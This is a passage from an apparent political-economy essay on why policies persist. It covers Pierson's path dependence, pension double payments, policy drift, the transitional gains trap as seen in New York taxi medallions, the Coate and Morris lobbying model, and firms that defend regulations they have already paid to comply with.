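Public pensions are a better example because the cost of switching systems can be calculated. Since 1939, Social Security in the United States has been a pay-as-you-go system, in which today's workers pay for today's pensions. In a funded system, each generation saves for its own retirement. If a country switches from pay-as-you-go to a funded system, workers during the transition have to support their parents' generation and also save for themselves. Pierson calls this the "double-payment problem".

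Suppose each generation is the same size and needs pensions worth 100, and savings double between working life and retirement (a return of about 2% a year over 35 years). Each generation can then fund its own pensions by saving 50.

| Generation | Pays for its parents | Saves for itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pay-as-you-go | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| At work during the switch | 100 | 50 | 150 |
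| All later generations | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The funded system looks much cheaper in the long run, but the generation that would have to approve the switch would pay 150 instead of 100 for the same pension. Its members have good reason to refuse, even if nobody has misled them and no lobby has pressured their representatives.

Borrowing does not remove the problem. The government could borrow 50 towards the pensions of current retirees, so that workers pay only 50 in tax and save 50 for themselves. By the next generation the debt has doubled to 100. If that generation pays off 50 and saves 50, it also pays 100 in total and leaves a debt of 50 to its children. Every later generation is in the same position, so nobody is better off than under pay-as-you-go.

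Discounting the gains leads to the same conclusion. Later generations each save 50, but money doubles in a generation, so the first of these gains is worth only 25 to the people who make the switch, the next is worth 12.5, and so on. Together the gains are worth 50, the same as the extra amount the switching generation has to pay, so with these numbers the old system is locked in but not inefficient. A case for funded pensions therefore has to rest on something else, such as faster economic growth or a preference for helping later generations.

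A pension system becomes more expensive to close as it matures, because workers have earned more pension rights that must still be honoured. If workers earn 2.5 units of pension rights for each year of a 40-year career, someone who has contributed for eight years is owed 20 units, and someone at the end of a career is owed 100.

Pierson uses this difference to explain why Margaret Thatcher changed British pensions much more than Ronald Reagan changed American ones. Labour and Conservative governments alternated during the 1960s and 1970s, and Britain never developed a mature earnings-based pension scheme. The scheme that finally began in 1978 was only eight years old when Parliament cut it back and encouraged people to take out private pensions. Social Security was more than 40 years old when Reagan took office.

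Maturity is a convincing part of the explanation, but comparing two cases cannot separate its effect from other causes. A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons faces far fewer veto points than an American president, and could probably have made bigger changes to an equally old scheme. Pierson's judgment that a major privatisation was "unthinkable" in the United States also depends on political conditions. Chile's military government moved workers to funded pensions in 1981, despite the cost of supporting people who had contributed to the old system.

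The double-payment calculation assumes that the government will keep its promises to pensioners. A government that broke them could avoid paying twice, and one reason governments keep them is that pensioners vote and have a strong lobby. The double payment is therefore a real switching cost, but whether anyone has to pay it depends partly on political power.

### Whether the returns really increase

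An institution can also last without increasing returns. In the computer example, the new system costs $45 million to install whether the old one has been running for two years or for ten. The state may keep the old system all that time because the gain from switching is too small to justify the expense. But if staff learn nothing new and nobody builds anything around the old system, leaving it becomes no harder, so the arrangement is stable but not path dependent in the narrow sense.

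Some institutions become less useful with age. Each new exception to a tax makes the rules harder to administer and gives advisers another way to help clients avoid tax. The tax may survive anyway because the people who benefit from the exceptions can block reform. In that case, returns are falling for the public as a whole, and only the beneficiaries have a growing reason to keep the system.

Pierson can reply that authority used to gain more authority is also a self-reinforcing process. But if every group that uses a policy to strengthen its own position counts as a source of increasing returns, the theory becomes so broad that it covers most of what public choice explains by rents. Pierson himself warns against "concept stretching" when other scholars use path dependence to mean only that history matters.

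One way to separate the cost of changing a policy from the difficulty of getting permission to change it is to ask whether a government with no opponents would still find the change expensive. Such a government could restore fair electoral districts at little expense, so the survival of unfair districts depends on power. But if it intended to pay existing pensioners in full, it would still face the double payment. Most policies fall between these cases.

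### Policies that undermine themselves

Feedback can also reduce support for a policy. In *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, Jacobs and Weaver (2010) argue that such effects are likely to be very common, although most research has focused on policies that build support. In 2015 they described three forms of this "self-undermining" feedback.

A policy can weaken its own support by imposing losses that organised groups did not expect. Since 2005, for example, American law has required fuel suppliers to use a minimum amount of biofuel, most of it corn ethanol. This helps corn growers but can raise the cost of animal feed. During the 2012 drought, livestock groups and several state governors asked the Environmental Protection Agency to waive the requirement, but their opposition was not enough to change the policy, and the agency refused.

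Opposition can also grow because politicians change how voters see a policy. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and a politician looking for an issue can draw attention to the losses. Suppose a reform gives $100 a year to 60% of households and takes $100 from the other 40%. More households gain than lose, so the reform may be popular at first. But once an opponent draws attention to the losses, if people care twice as much about them as about gains, the weighted total is 60 in favour and 80 against.

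Finally, a policy can lose support as more alternatives become available. Discontent with a policy may achieve little until someone has worked out a replacement. After 1981, critics of pay-as-you-go pensions could point to Chile's individual retirement accounts. Experience with a policy can also produce alternatives, because officials who learn about its faults may also learn how to design something better.

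A policy can also provoke organised opposition. Many of the regulations that the United States adopted in the early 1970s applied to a wide range of industries. David Vogel, whose work Pierson cites, found that this made executives more aware of their common interests and led them to create or revive organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, treats such reactions as a product of the policies themselves. *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* adds that some policies never take hold and others unravel over time. A new benefit may therefore fail to create the supporters that reformers expect.

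Jacobs and Weaver also question the assumption that positive feedback brings stability and negative feedback brings change. For example, after Congress made the early pensions for American Civil War veterans more generous, veterans organised to demand further improvements. This positive feedback made the programme grow rather than keeping it stable, and a programme that keeps growing may eventually cost more than taxpayers will accept. Mild negative feedback could make a policy last longer by prompting legislators to trim it before opposition becomes serious.

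### Change without repeal

Other political scientists object that the theory leads scholars to look for the wrong kind of change. Scholars who look only for repeals will see long periods of stability broken by occasional upheavals. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2005 that gradual changes can transform institutions while leaving the original rules in place. They and others, including Jacob Hacker and James Mahoney, have described several ways this happens.

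Drift occurs when a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change. The US federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and was still at that level in 2025. Consumer prices rose by about half over that period, so the minimum wage lost about a third of its purchasing power without a vote to reduce it. Hacker found a broader form of drift in American social policy, where programmes survived but covered a smaller share of the risks people faced as jobs and families changed. Drift can affect any rule that contains a fixed number, including computing-power thresholds in AI law.

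Layering means adding new rules beside old ones, which gradually become less important. A government that cannot afford to replace a public pension might offer tax relief on private savings instead. Nobody has to pay twice at first, but if wealthier workers begin to rely mainly on their private accounts, they may become less willing to defend the public system. American farm law is also layered because each new farm bill leaves the price-support statutes of 1938 and 1949 in place.

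In conversion, officials or judges use an existing rule for a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 mainly to restrain large business combinations. In 1908 the Supreme Court applied it to a boycott organised by a hatters' union. Employers could then use the Act against organised labour, although its wording had not changed.

Mahoney and Thelen suggested in 2010 that the form of change depends on whether defenders can block a new law and on how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the old one. In their scheme, displacement means that new rules replace the old ones outright.

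| | Little freedom in applying the rule | Much freedom in applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

The table is a useful starting point but does not fit every case. Officials have very little freedom in applying a minimum wage of $7.25, yet the wage has drifted because prices rose and Congress did not respond. How a rule is written may matter as much as who enforces it. If Congress had linked the wage to prices in 2009, the veto points that prevented an increase would have protected the wage's value.

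### What the theory still rules out

Layering fits easily with path dependence. North expected reformers to work at the margins, and adding a private pension is a sensible response to the high cost of replacing a public one. Conversion can fit too, because using an existing law or agency for a new purpose costs less than creating a new one. Pierson describes path-dependent change as "bounded" because earlier commitments narrow the choice of reforms without removing it.

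Through drift, the text of a minimum-wage law may stay locked in while inflation steadily erodes its effect. Employers who want a lower real wage only have to block an increase, while workers who want to preserve the real wage have to get one passed. A claim of lock-in therefore has to specify whether it concerns the rule or its effects.

Self-undermining feedback is a more serious difficulty. If an old policy survives, a scholar can say that the self-reinforcing process was strong enough, and if it ends, the scholar can say that something eroded the process. An explanation that fits both outcomes equally well cannot predict which will occur. Pierson acknowledges that scholars often identify the causes of a break only afterwards, and that most large cases involve too many possible causes and too few comparable countries.

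Researchers can test the theory once they identify the source of increasing returns in advance. If set-up costs hold a policy in place, attempts to abandon it should succeed more often when equipment is due for replacement. If the source is coordination, a common deadline should make the change much easier. If accumulated pension rights are responsible, governments should replace young schemes more often than mature ones, even where the number of veto points is the same.

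In this narrower form, the theory predicts that when people have built heavily on a policy for decades, a government cannot abandon it with little disruption, new investment or compensation. If a government does so, the expense and disruption of repeal were not what kept the policy in place. The policy's survival and an expensive or disruptive repeal are both compatible with the theory, so a single case rarely settles whether it is right.

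A repeal rate that falls as laws age would not prove path dependence. If half of all new laws had a constant 20% chance of repeal each year and the other half a constant 2% chance, the average repeal rate would be 11% in the first year. After ten years most of the fragile laws would be gone, and the rate among the survivors would be only about 4%, even though no law had become harder to repeal. To show path dependence, researchers would have to track whether particular laws become harder to abandon over time, or compare laws that were equally vulnerable when they were new.

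## The public-choice explanation

A law can outlive its purpose even if few people have made investments or plans that depend on it. Public-choice economists have proposed several mechanisms for this. Some don't require a lobby, although critics often treat them all as a single story about special interests.

### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

Suppose limits on sugar imports cost 100 million consumers $1.20 each a year and bring in an extra $100 million a year for 20 sugar producers. The country loses $20 million a year overall. But the average producer gains $5 million, and could spend $1 million on lobbying and still be $4 million better off. A consumer who spent an hour writing to a legislator would use time worth more than $1.20, and one letter would almost certainly change nothing.

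Consumers would have $2 million to fight the import limits if each gave two cents, but each has a reason to leave the giving to others. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, concluded that members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless somebody compels them or rewards them separately for joining. The insurance that the American Association of Retired Persons sold to its members was one such reward. Small groups can sometimes act without compulsion or separate rewards. A producer with 40% of the sugar market would gain $40 million from the limits, so it would pay for the whole campaign even if the other 19 producers refused to help.

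Consumers may also not know about the cost. McChesney, in *Of Stranded Costs and Stranded Hopes*, points out that someone who stands to lose a dollar has little reason to find out why. It is often unclear whether ignorance or free-riding explains a particular regulation, though the remedies differ. Publicity might inform consumers, but they can still leave the work of opposing the regulation to others.

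A group's size is not a reliable guide to its strength. Oliver objects in *Paradox of group size* that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. For example, a demonstration needs only a minimum number of committed students, and a large university is more likely to have them. A group's strength may depend on whether a few members care enough to do the work, and a large group can have such members even if the average stake is tiny.

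Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, applied similar reasoning to regulators. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. He also explained why industries often prefer limits on competition to cash. American oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. Limits on entry prevent this sharing, and Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

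Stigler's own tests gave mixed results. In the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railways specialised in long hauls and had less to fear from trucks. This fits his theory well. He also expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but only nine of his 22 estimates for 11 occupations were statistically significant. ProMarket's reassessment, fifty years after the article appeared, describes his claim about industries acquiring regulation as too sweeping.

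### The transitional gains trap

A limit on entry can create a valuable asset. Suppose a city restricts the number of taxis, and each licence brings its holder $10,000 a year more than a driver could earn in open competition. If investors expect a 5% return, they will pay $200,000 for the licence. Economists call this capitalisation, meaning that an asset's price rises to reflect the future rents it brings.

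The first holder, who got the licence free, can sell it for $200,000 and retire. The buyer receives $10,000 a year on that investment, no more than the money would earn elsewhere. If the city abolishes the limit, the buyer loses the whole $200,000. A buyer who borrowed $150,000 of it would still owe that amount.

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) described how people in a protected industry may be doing no better than anyone else, yet would suffer large losses if the protection ended. The policy then looks like a failure even for them. The people who gained from it may have left the industry years ago.

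A gradual repeal reduces the loss without removing it. If the city announces that the limit will end in ten years, the remaining rents are worth about $77,000, so the price of a licence immediately falls by about $123,000. Buyers who expect a 5% chance of repeal each year will pay only $100,000 for a licence and earn 10% a year for as long as the limit lasts. The case for compensating them is weaker, because they already received a discount for the risk, but they still have $100,000 to lose and a reason to oppose repeal.

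In principle, the public could buy the owners out. In *Achieving Deregulation* (1978), Tullock argued that consumers gain more from ending a monopoly than its owners lose, so compensation could leave everyone better off. But a tax on taxi fares large enough to compensate owners in full might keep fares nearly as high as before. A buyout works better where regulation also makes production wasteful, as Tullock thought it nearly always does, because the savings from lower costs can help pay for it.

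Offsetting Behaviour, an economics blog, proposed a buyout of this kind in 2012 for Canadian dairy farmers, whose production quotas are valuable assets. Canada would abolish the quotas and import tariffs, borrow money to compensate the farmers, and repay the debt with a tax on dairy products. Even with the tax, milk would be slightly cheaper than before. But voters might notice the new tax and not the lower price, and farmers might hold out for a larger payment. The government also can't credibly promise not to help the farmers again later.

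### New York's taxi medallions

New York City requires each yellow cab to have a medallion, a permit that owners can sell. In 2004 the economist John Kay used medallions, then worth about $250,000 each, to explain Tullock's trap. The number of cabs had stayed at about 12,000 for more than 60 years. A driver who started after the Second World War could have retired on the increase in the medallion's value, but newer owners used their extra fares to repay the loans for their medallions. Kay concluded that New York "cannot now be deregulated" because deregulation would wipe out these owners' savings.

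The average price of a New York taxi medallion reached $1.32 million in 2014, according to city sales data in Daus (2022), *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. To justify that price at a 5% return, a medallion would have to earn $66,000 a year in rent indefinitely. Rents probably do not explain the whole price. In a *New York Times* investigation, Brian Rosenthal found that a handful of industry leaders had driven up prices and created a bubble. One driver who made about $30,000 in 2014 signed a contract that required him to pay $1.7 million.

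The city had a stake in high prices too. Documented's *NYC Yellow Taxi Medallion Crisis, Explained* (2021) puts the city's earnings from medallions at nearly $855 million and describes a 2011 internal memo in which an analyst at the taxi commission warned of a possible crisis. Tullock thought governments created transitional gains by mistake, but Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, argues that politicians can use them to extract rents. New York's sales fit this argument fairly well, because when a city sells a permit at the market price, it collects the future rents in advance and the driver gets no windfall.

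Uber and Lyft then entered the market with drivers who did not need medallions. Taxi rides fell from 13 million in January 2013 to 9.6 million in January 2016 and 6.7 million in January 2019, as the Brooklyn Eagle (2025) reports. By May 2021, during the pandemic, the average medallion sold for $79,106, 94% below the peak. A year later the price had risen to $137,330.

Kay was right that repeal would be difficult, but the owners' rents were much less secure than the rule. The medallion requirement stayed in force while the value of medallions collapsed, which is an example of drift. The owners' losses gave them a strong reason to defend the limit on yellow cabs, but that limit did not stop passengers from using another service.

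The debts did not fall with the price. In 2021 the city announced a $65 million relief fund, and after protests and a hunger strike it agreed to a larger scheme. *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (New York Focus, 2024) reports that participating lenders cut each loan to $200,000, of which the city paid $30,000. Drivers were to repay the other $170,000 over 25 years at just over 7% interest, and the city guaranteed the loans. *Mayor Adams, TLC, Senator Schumer Celebrates $350 Million in Debt Relief* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023) reports that nearly 1,800 owners had received more than $350 million in relief by January 2023. Hundreds of others were left out because their lenders refused to take part.

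The relief averaged about $195,000 per owner, but most of it was debt that lenders forgave. The city's $30,000 payments totaled nearly $62 million by May 2024, and it had set aside roughly $46 million more for defaults. Together these amounts equal about an eighth of what the city had earned from medallions. The city also paid only after the rents had collapsed and got no repeal in return, so this was not the kind of buyout Tullock proposed.

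### Money already spent on winning

In 1984, Robert McCormick, William Shughart and Robert Tollison proposed a different reason for the lack of deregulation. Firms that compete for a privilege spend money on lobbyists and lawyers, and abolishing the privilege later does not bring that money back. The gain from deregulation is therefore smaller than the loss the regulation originally caused.

Suppose a monopoly raises the price of a product from $10 to $12, and sales fall from 1.2 million units a year to 1 million. The owner gains $2 million a year. Consumers lose that $2 million and another $200,000 because some of them stop buying the product. At 5% interest, with the first year's profit arriving at once, the owner's gains are worth $42 million today, and the loss from forgone purchases is $4.2 million. If rival firms spend the full $42 million competing for the monopoly, creating it costs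 society $46.2 million. Abolishing it soon afterwards saves only about $4 million, because the firms have already spent their money and ending the owner's profits only transfers them to consumers.

Under this argument, abolishing the monopoly is still worthwhile if it can be done cheaply, because sunk costs are not a reason to keep it. But a government that counts everybody's gains equally would never create the monopoly, and would not abolish an existing one if passing the reform took $10 million of effort. The mechanism explains less about consumers, who would gain $2.2 million a year from lower prices however much the firms once spent on lobbying.

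The argument also depends on the lobbying being over. *Enduring Rents* (Aidt and Hillman, 2008) shows that the whole cost is sunk only if the winner's privilege is completely secure. If the winner has a 10% chance each year of having to compete for it again, the privilege is worth less, and in the paper's model the first contest uses up $14 million instead of $42 million. Later contests use up the other $28 million in present value, which permanent deregulation after the first contest would also save. The argument therefore fits farm support rather badly, because farm groups have to lobby again whenever Congress takes up a farm bill.

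Deregulation can also create new markets. *Welfare Gains from Innovation-Induced Rent Seeking* (Abbott and Brady, 1991) argues that McCormick, Shughart and Tollison underestimate the gains because they look only at an existing market. Its example is American air-pollution rules that kept firms from using cheaper ways to cut emissions. The omission could be large, since an estimate based only on cheaper yellow cabs, for instance, would have missed the value of ride-hailing.

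### Reforms that voters reject and would later have liked

A harmful policy can survive a vote even when most people would be better off without it. Suppose 100 voters are deciding whether to abolish a tariff. Forty work in export industries and know they will each gain 1. The other 60 work in protected industries. Of these, 20 will move to better jobs and gain 1, and 40 will lose 1, but nobody knows which of them will gain.

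| Voters | Number | Effect of reform on each | Vote now | Vote if they knew the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export workers | 40 | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Protected workers who will gain | 20 | +1 | No | Yes |
| Protected workers who will lose | 40 | −1 | No | No |

Each protected worker has a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, an expected loss of 1/3. All 60 therefore vote against the reform and it fails, although it would have benefited 60 of the 100 voters and produced a net gain of 20. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) gives this example with stakes one-fifth as large; they are scaled up here to give round numbers. The result does not depend on lobbying, sunk costs, irrationality or risk aversion.

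The winners could promise to compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners paid 2/3, the 40 losers would get back everything they lost, and each winner would still be 1/3 better off. But after the reform the winners would be a majority and could vote to stop the payments. Protected workers who foresee this have no reason to trust the promise.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a bad reform. Suppose ten of 100 voters are sure to gain. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 5 each and 70 will lose 1 each, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each expects to gain 1/3 on average, so the reform passes. Afterwards the 70 losers know that they have lost and can vote to reverse it. If voters reject a reform, they don't learn who would have gained, so the next vote will go the same way. Over time this favours the existing policy. The prospect of a reversal can make things worse, because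 workers may not retrain for a reform that might soon end.

Fernandez and Rodrik's evidence comes from Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies to trade despite opposition from business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policies. The model predicts this, but there is another possible explanation. Ciccone (2004), in a comment on *Resistance to Reform*, points out that a reform encourages people to move into the activities it favours. They will then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it beforehand with full knowledge of its effects. Exporters who defended free trade in 1985 might therefore have done so because their interests had changed, not because they had misjudged them in 1960.

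If uncertainty is the obstacle, better information may remove it. A trial in one region could show which workers find better jobs, and in the first example only 20 of the 60 opponents need to learn that they would gain. Information would not overcome opposition from taxi owners, who know exactly what they would lose.

### Veto points

Veto points, such as the Senate's 60-vote rule, can keep a policy in place even if nobody earns a rent from it. Suppose three bodies must all agree before a tariff can change, and their preferred rates are 10%, 15% and 30%. If the tariff is now 25%, the third body blocks any cut and the other two block any increase. If an earlier government had set it at 12%, they could not change that rate either. Any tariff between 10% and 30% will last, so the current rate depends on what the earlier government chose.

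A policy can also survive for years without defenders, because agreement on repeal does not guarantee quick action. If a repeal has to get through four committees in the same year, and each has a 50% chance of finding time for it, the chance of success is about 6% a year and the average wait is 16 years. With one committee, the average wait would be two years. These figures are correct only if the committees' timetables are unrelated, which is unlikely, and a crisis would probably push the bill to the top of every agenda.

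The same procedures delay new policies, so veto points protect the absence of regulation as well as existing regulation. Veto points also make a law no harder to repeal in its fiftieth year than in its first, unless their number grows or the bodies move further apart. This produces lock-in without path dependence in the narrow sense.

### Could the beneficiaries have won anyway?

The main objection to the lobbying explanation, as with farm support, is that a lobby that can keep a policy should also be able to win it from scratch. Lott and Reynolds (1989), in *Production Costs and Deregulation*, note that Stigler's approach assumes this kind of symmetry, with politicians regulating when support outweighs opposition and deregulating when the balance changes. Concentrated benefits alone therefore fail the counterfactual test for lock-in.

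A theory based on a stable balance of interests also has trouble explaining change. Keeler (1984) observed in *Theories of regulation and the deregulation movement* that special-interest theories had barely won acceptance when the United States began to deregulate airlines and other industries. Keeler thought an extended version of the theory could explain both regulation and reform, but McChesney doubts that anyone could have used changing conditions to predict which industries would be deregulated next.

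Part of the lobbying explanation can still hold if legislation has to pass several veto points. A group that wants a new law has to win at every stage, while a group that wants to keep an old one has to win at only one. If a lobby has a 50% chance of winning at each of four stages, it has a 6% chance of getting a new policy and a 94% chance of blocking a repeal. A law that passed in unusual circumstances, such as those of 1933, could then last for decades with the support of a lobby that could not have got it passed in normal times.

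A policy can also create new defenders. McChesney's examples are unions that bargain for a share of a protected firm's profits and households whose cheap telephone service depended on higher charges for businesses. Neither group would have had these benefits to defend without the regulation, so this is a form of policy feedback.

Tullock's trap only partly avoids the objection. If a city without a limit introduced one and gave its drivers the licences, each driver would gain $200,000, the same amount that a licence holder elsewhere would lose from repeal. If politicians responded only to the sums at stake, both groups would be equally persuasive. The trap produces lock-in if losses count for more than gains of the same size, and they often do. A driver facing bankruptcy will probably fight harder, and get more public sympathy, than one who has missed a windfall.

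McCormick, Shughart and Tollison's argument is stronger because firms in a country that has created a monopoly have already spent money on winning it, which is a real difference from a country that has not created one. But the argument explains the choices of a government that weighs total gains and losses, and public-choice economists don't usually expect governments to behave that way.

Fernandez and Rodrik's mechanism avoids the objection. The 60 protected workers vote to keep the tariff in a country that already has it, but if the country had never had it, the 60 people who do better under free trade would vote against introducing it, provided they knew how it would affect them. In Coate and Morris's formal answer, firms still lobby, but they have a stronger motive after the policy is adopted because they make investments that pay off only while it lasts.

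## A model that joins the two explanations

Coate and Morris show how a switching cost and a lobby can together produce lock-in when neither would alone. Their paper circulated from 1995 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1999.

### The firm and the policy-maker

Their model has two periods, and in each of them a firm operates in sector A or sector B. The sectors could be two regions, or they could be exporting and producing for a protected home market. Changing sector costs the firm *s* each time. A policy such as a tariff makes B more profitable but costs the citizens money if the firm is there. Suppose the amounts for one period are:

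| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Profit in A | 10 |
| Profit in B with the policy | 14 |
| Profit in B without the policy | 6 |
| Cost of changing sector (*s*) | 2 |
| Cost of the policy to citizens when the firm is in B | 10 |

Within a single period, the firm earns most by being in B when the policy is in force and in A when it is not. If the policy is in force, moving from A to B earns the firm 12 after the cost of the move, compared with 10 for staying. If it is not in force, moving from B to A earns 8 after the cost of the move, compared with 6 for staying. The policy is wasteful because it costs the citizens 10 and raises profits in B by only 8.

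At the start of the second period, a policy-maker decides whether the policy will be in force. The policy-maker cares about personal gain and the total wealth of the firm and the citizens, and will give up γ units of total wealth for 1 unit of personal gain. In this example, γ is 2. The firm can promise a contribution in return for the policy. The citizens offer nothing because each loses too little to make organising worthwhile.

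### What the firm would pay and what it needs to pay

If the firm starts the second period in A, the policy would raise its profit from 10 to 12, so it would pay up to 2. Total wealth would fall from 10 to 2, because the firm would have 12 and the citizens would lose 10. The policy-maker wants 1 unit of personal gain for every 2 units of wealth lost, so would accept no less than 4. The firm will not pay 4 for something worth 2, so the policy is not adopted.

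If the firm starts in B, then without the policy it would have to move back to A and would earn 8. With the policy it stays in B and earns 14, so it would pay up to 6 for the policy. Total wealth falls from 8 to 4, and the policy-maker accepts a contribution of 2, so the firm pays and the policy is in force.

| | Firm starts in A | Firm starts in B |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm would pay | 2 | 6 |
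| Loss of total wealth | 8 | 4 |
| Smallest contribution needed | 4 | 2 |
| Policy in force | No | Yes |

Let *G* be the extra profit that B offers over A when the policy is in force (here 14 − 10 = 4). Let *D* be the citizens' cost minus *G* (here 10 − 4 = 6), which is the wealth the policy would destroy if moving were free.

- Starting in A, the firm would pay *G* − *s* and needs to pay (*D* + *s*)/γ.
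- Starting in B, the firm would pay *G* + *s* and needs to pay (*D* − *s*)/γ.

A firm in B would therefore pay 2*s* more than a firm in A. Half of the difference is the cost of moving in, which the firm in A has yet to pay, and the other half is the cost of moving out, which the firm in B would have to pay. The money already spent matters only because a firm in A would still have to spend it, which is in line with Pierson's objection to the term "sunk costs". The policy-maker's price is also lower when the firm is in B, because abolishing the policy would then lead to a move that uses up real resources.

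### How the first period decides the second

Suppose the firm begins the first period in A and foresees all of this. If the policy is in force, moving to B earns the firm 12 in the first period. In the second it earns 14 and contributes 2, for a total of 24 over both periods. Staying in A would earn 20, so the firm moves and the policy continues. If the policy is not in force, moving to B would earn 4 in the first period and 12 in the second, which is less than the 20 from staying in A. The firm therefore stays, and there is no policy in the second period either. These two outcomes together meet both conditions for lock-in.

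If moving is free (*s* = 0), history has no effect. The firm would pay up to 4 for the policy from either sector and would need to contribute only 3, so the policy is in force in the second period whatever happened in the first. A policy-maker with a γ of 1 would require 6, which is more than the firm would pay, so the policy would not be in force from either starting point.

The higher the switching cost, the wider the range of policy-makers for whom the firm's starting sector makes a difference:

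| *s* | No policy from either sector | Policy only if the firm starts in B | Policy from either sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | γ up to 1.5 | – | γ above 1.5 |
| 1 | γ up to 1 | γ from 1 to 2.33 | γ above 2.33 |
| 2 | γ up to 0.67 | γ from 0.67 to 4 | γ above 4 |
| 3 | γ up to 0.43 | γ from 0.43 to 9 | γ above 9 |

Coate and Morris keep the switching cost fixed, so leaving B never becomes harder than it was just after the move. But if the firm kept adding machinery that is useful only in B, and *s* rose from 1 to 3, a policy-maker with a γ of 0.8 who would have dropped the policy at the start would now keep it. With a rising switching cost, the model produces path dependence in the narrow sense.

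The result also depends on voters not reacting to the first-period policy by electing someone less open to lobbying. If they did, and γ fell from 2 to 0.5, the firm would need to contribute 8 to keep a policy worth only 6 to it, so the policy would end.

### Temporary policies and temporary reforms

Lock-in can also prevent useful policies from starting. Suppose having the firm in B during the first period brings the citizens a one-off benefit of 12, perhaps because it provides jobs in a slump. One period of the policy, followed by the firm's return to A, would raise total wealth over both periods from 20 to 22, but two periods would reduce it to 18. A policy-maker with a γ of 0.8 who expects to lose the next election would refuse the policy, because the firm would persuade the next policy-maker to keep it. Coate and Morris call this a political failure. A list of surviving policies would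 not reveal it, because the policy was never adopted.

The same reasoning suggests that a short suspension can have permanent effects. Coate and Morris apply it to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which often lend on condition that a government reforms its policies. The model gives a reason why a reform might outlast the loan. If the firm starts in B, γ is 1 and a lender pays the government to go without the policy for one period, the firm does best to move to A, where it no longer finds the policy worth buying.

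The suspension fails if the firm expects to win the policy back cheaply. With a γ of 3, the firm would earn more by staying in B without the policy for one period and lobbying in the next. Reformers who suspend a policy therefore need beneficiaries to believe that it will not return soon, or at least that getting it back will be expensive.

### When a regulated firm defends a restriction

The policy in the model benefits the firm. Many regulations instead impose costs on firms, and past spending gives firms a much weaker reason to defend them. Suppose a firm has spent $50 million on equipment to comply with a rule and pays $10 million a year to run it. Repeal would not recover the $50 million, but it would save $10 million a year, which is worth $200 million at 5% interest. The firm should favour repeal however much it spent on the equipment. If the equipment cost nothing to run, the firm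 would be indifferent to repeal.

The answer can change if rivals must spend the same $50 million on equipment to enter the market. At 5% interest, that is equivalent to $2.5 million a year. Running costs add $10 million, so newcomers will stay away unless higher prices bring them an extra $12.5 million a year. If prices have risen by that much, and repeal then lets newcomers in without the equipment, prices fall back. The existing firm loses $12.5 million a year in revenue and saves only $10 million in running costs. The difference of $2.5 million a year is worth $50 million, which is what the firm spent. Its position is much like that of Tullock's taxi owners.

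American cement makers may have been in this position. Ryan (2012) estimates in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* that the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 raised the sunk cost of entering the industry and cost the cement market between $810 million and $3.2 billion in lost surplus. An analysis that ignored entry would have got the direction of the effect on existing firms wrong. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* applies similar reasoning to government favours. In a growing industry, new firms enter and compete away the rents that lobbying wins. In a declining industry, modest rents do not justify building a new plant, so existing firms keep them and lobby harder.

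A firm may also resist repeal if it would have to spend money to adjust, though repealing a minimum standard does not usually oblige anyone to change a product. If a redesign would cost $250 million and save $10 million a year, the firm can keep its current design. It has a reason to object only if cheaper rivals would force it to redesign or lose sales, or if another rule would replace the repealed one.

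### Mercury, appliances and cars

After paying to comply with a rule they had opposed, American power companies supported keeping it. E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule* reports that the industry had fought the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on mercury and other toxic emissions in court. In July 2018, while the agency was reviewing the rule, the Clean Energy Group (2018) and six other organisations, including two unions, asked it to keep the limits. They estimated that plant owners had already spent more than $18 billion on compliance.

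Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018) reports that American Electric Power, Duke Energy and others wanted to keep the rule because they could not recoup the money, which, taken literally, is the sunk-cost mistake. The joint letter gives a better reason. In many states, regulators were still deciding whether companies could add the equipment's cost to customers' bills, and they might refuse if the federal rule disappeared, so some of the $18 billion was still at stake. The groups also suggested testing less often at plants that ran less often, which would reduce a recurring cost without removing the rule that justified the equipment.

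The reversal is good evidence that compliance can change an industry's interests, but the companies were probably defending their right to recover costs rather than a rent. In effect, they asked only to keep a rule they had already paid to comply with. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the previous administration's 2024 amendments to the rule (EPA 2026). It expected the repeal to save $670 million in compliance costs, presumably money that plant owners had not yet spent.

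Appliance makers have drawn a similar line between old rules and new ones. In 2025 the Department of Energy proposed to weaken or remove efficiency standards for 17 products. deLaski counted more than 30 comments from manufacturers and their associations against the proposals and none in favour (*Manufacturers Warn Trump's Proposed Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Would Strand Investments*). deLaski's group campaigns for the standards, but the manufacturers gave specific reasons. Makers of taps and other plumbing products expected imports, mainly from China, to flood the market as soon as the limit on water flow was loosened. Stephen Yurek, who led the air-conditioning makers' association, told Dabbs that American producers would have to re-engineer their products and find new components (*DOE efficiency rollbacks could trigger cheap imports, manufacturers say*, 2025).

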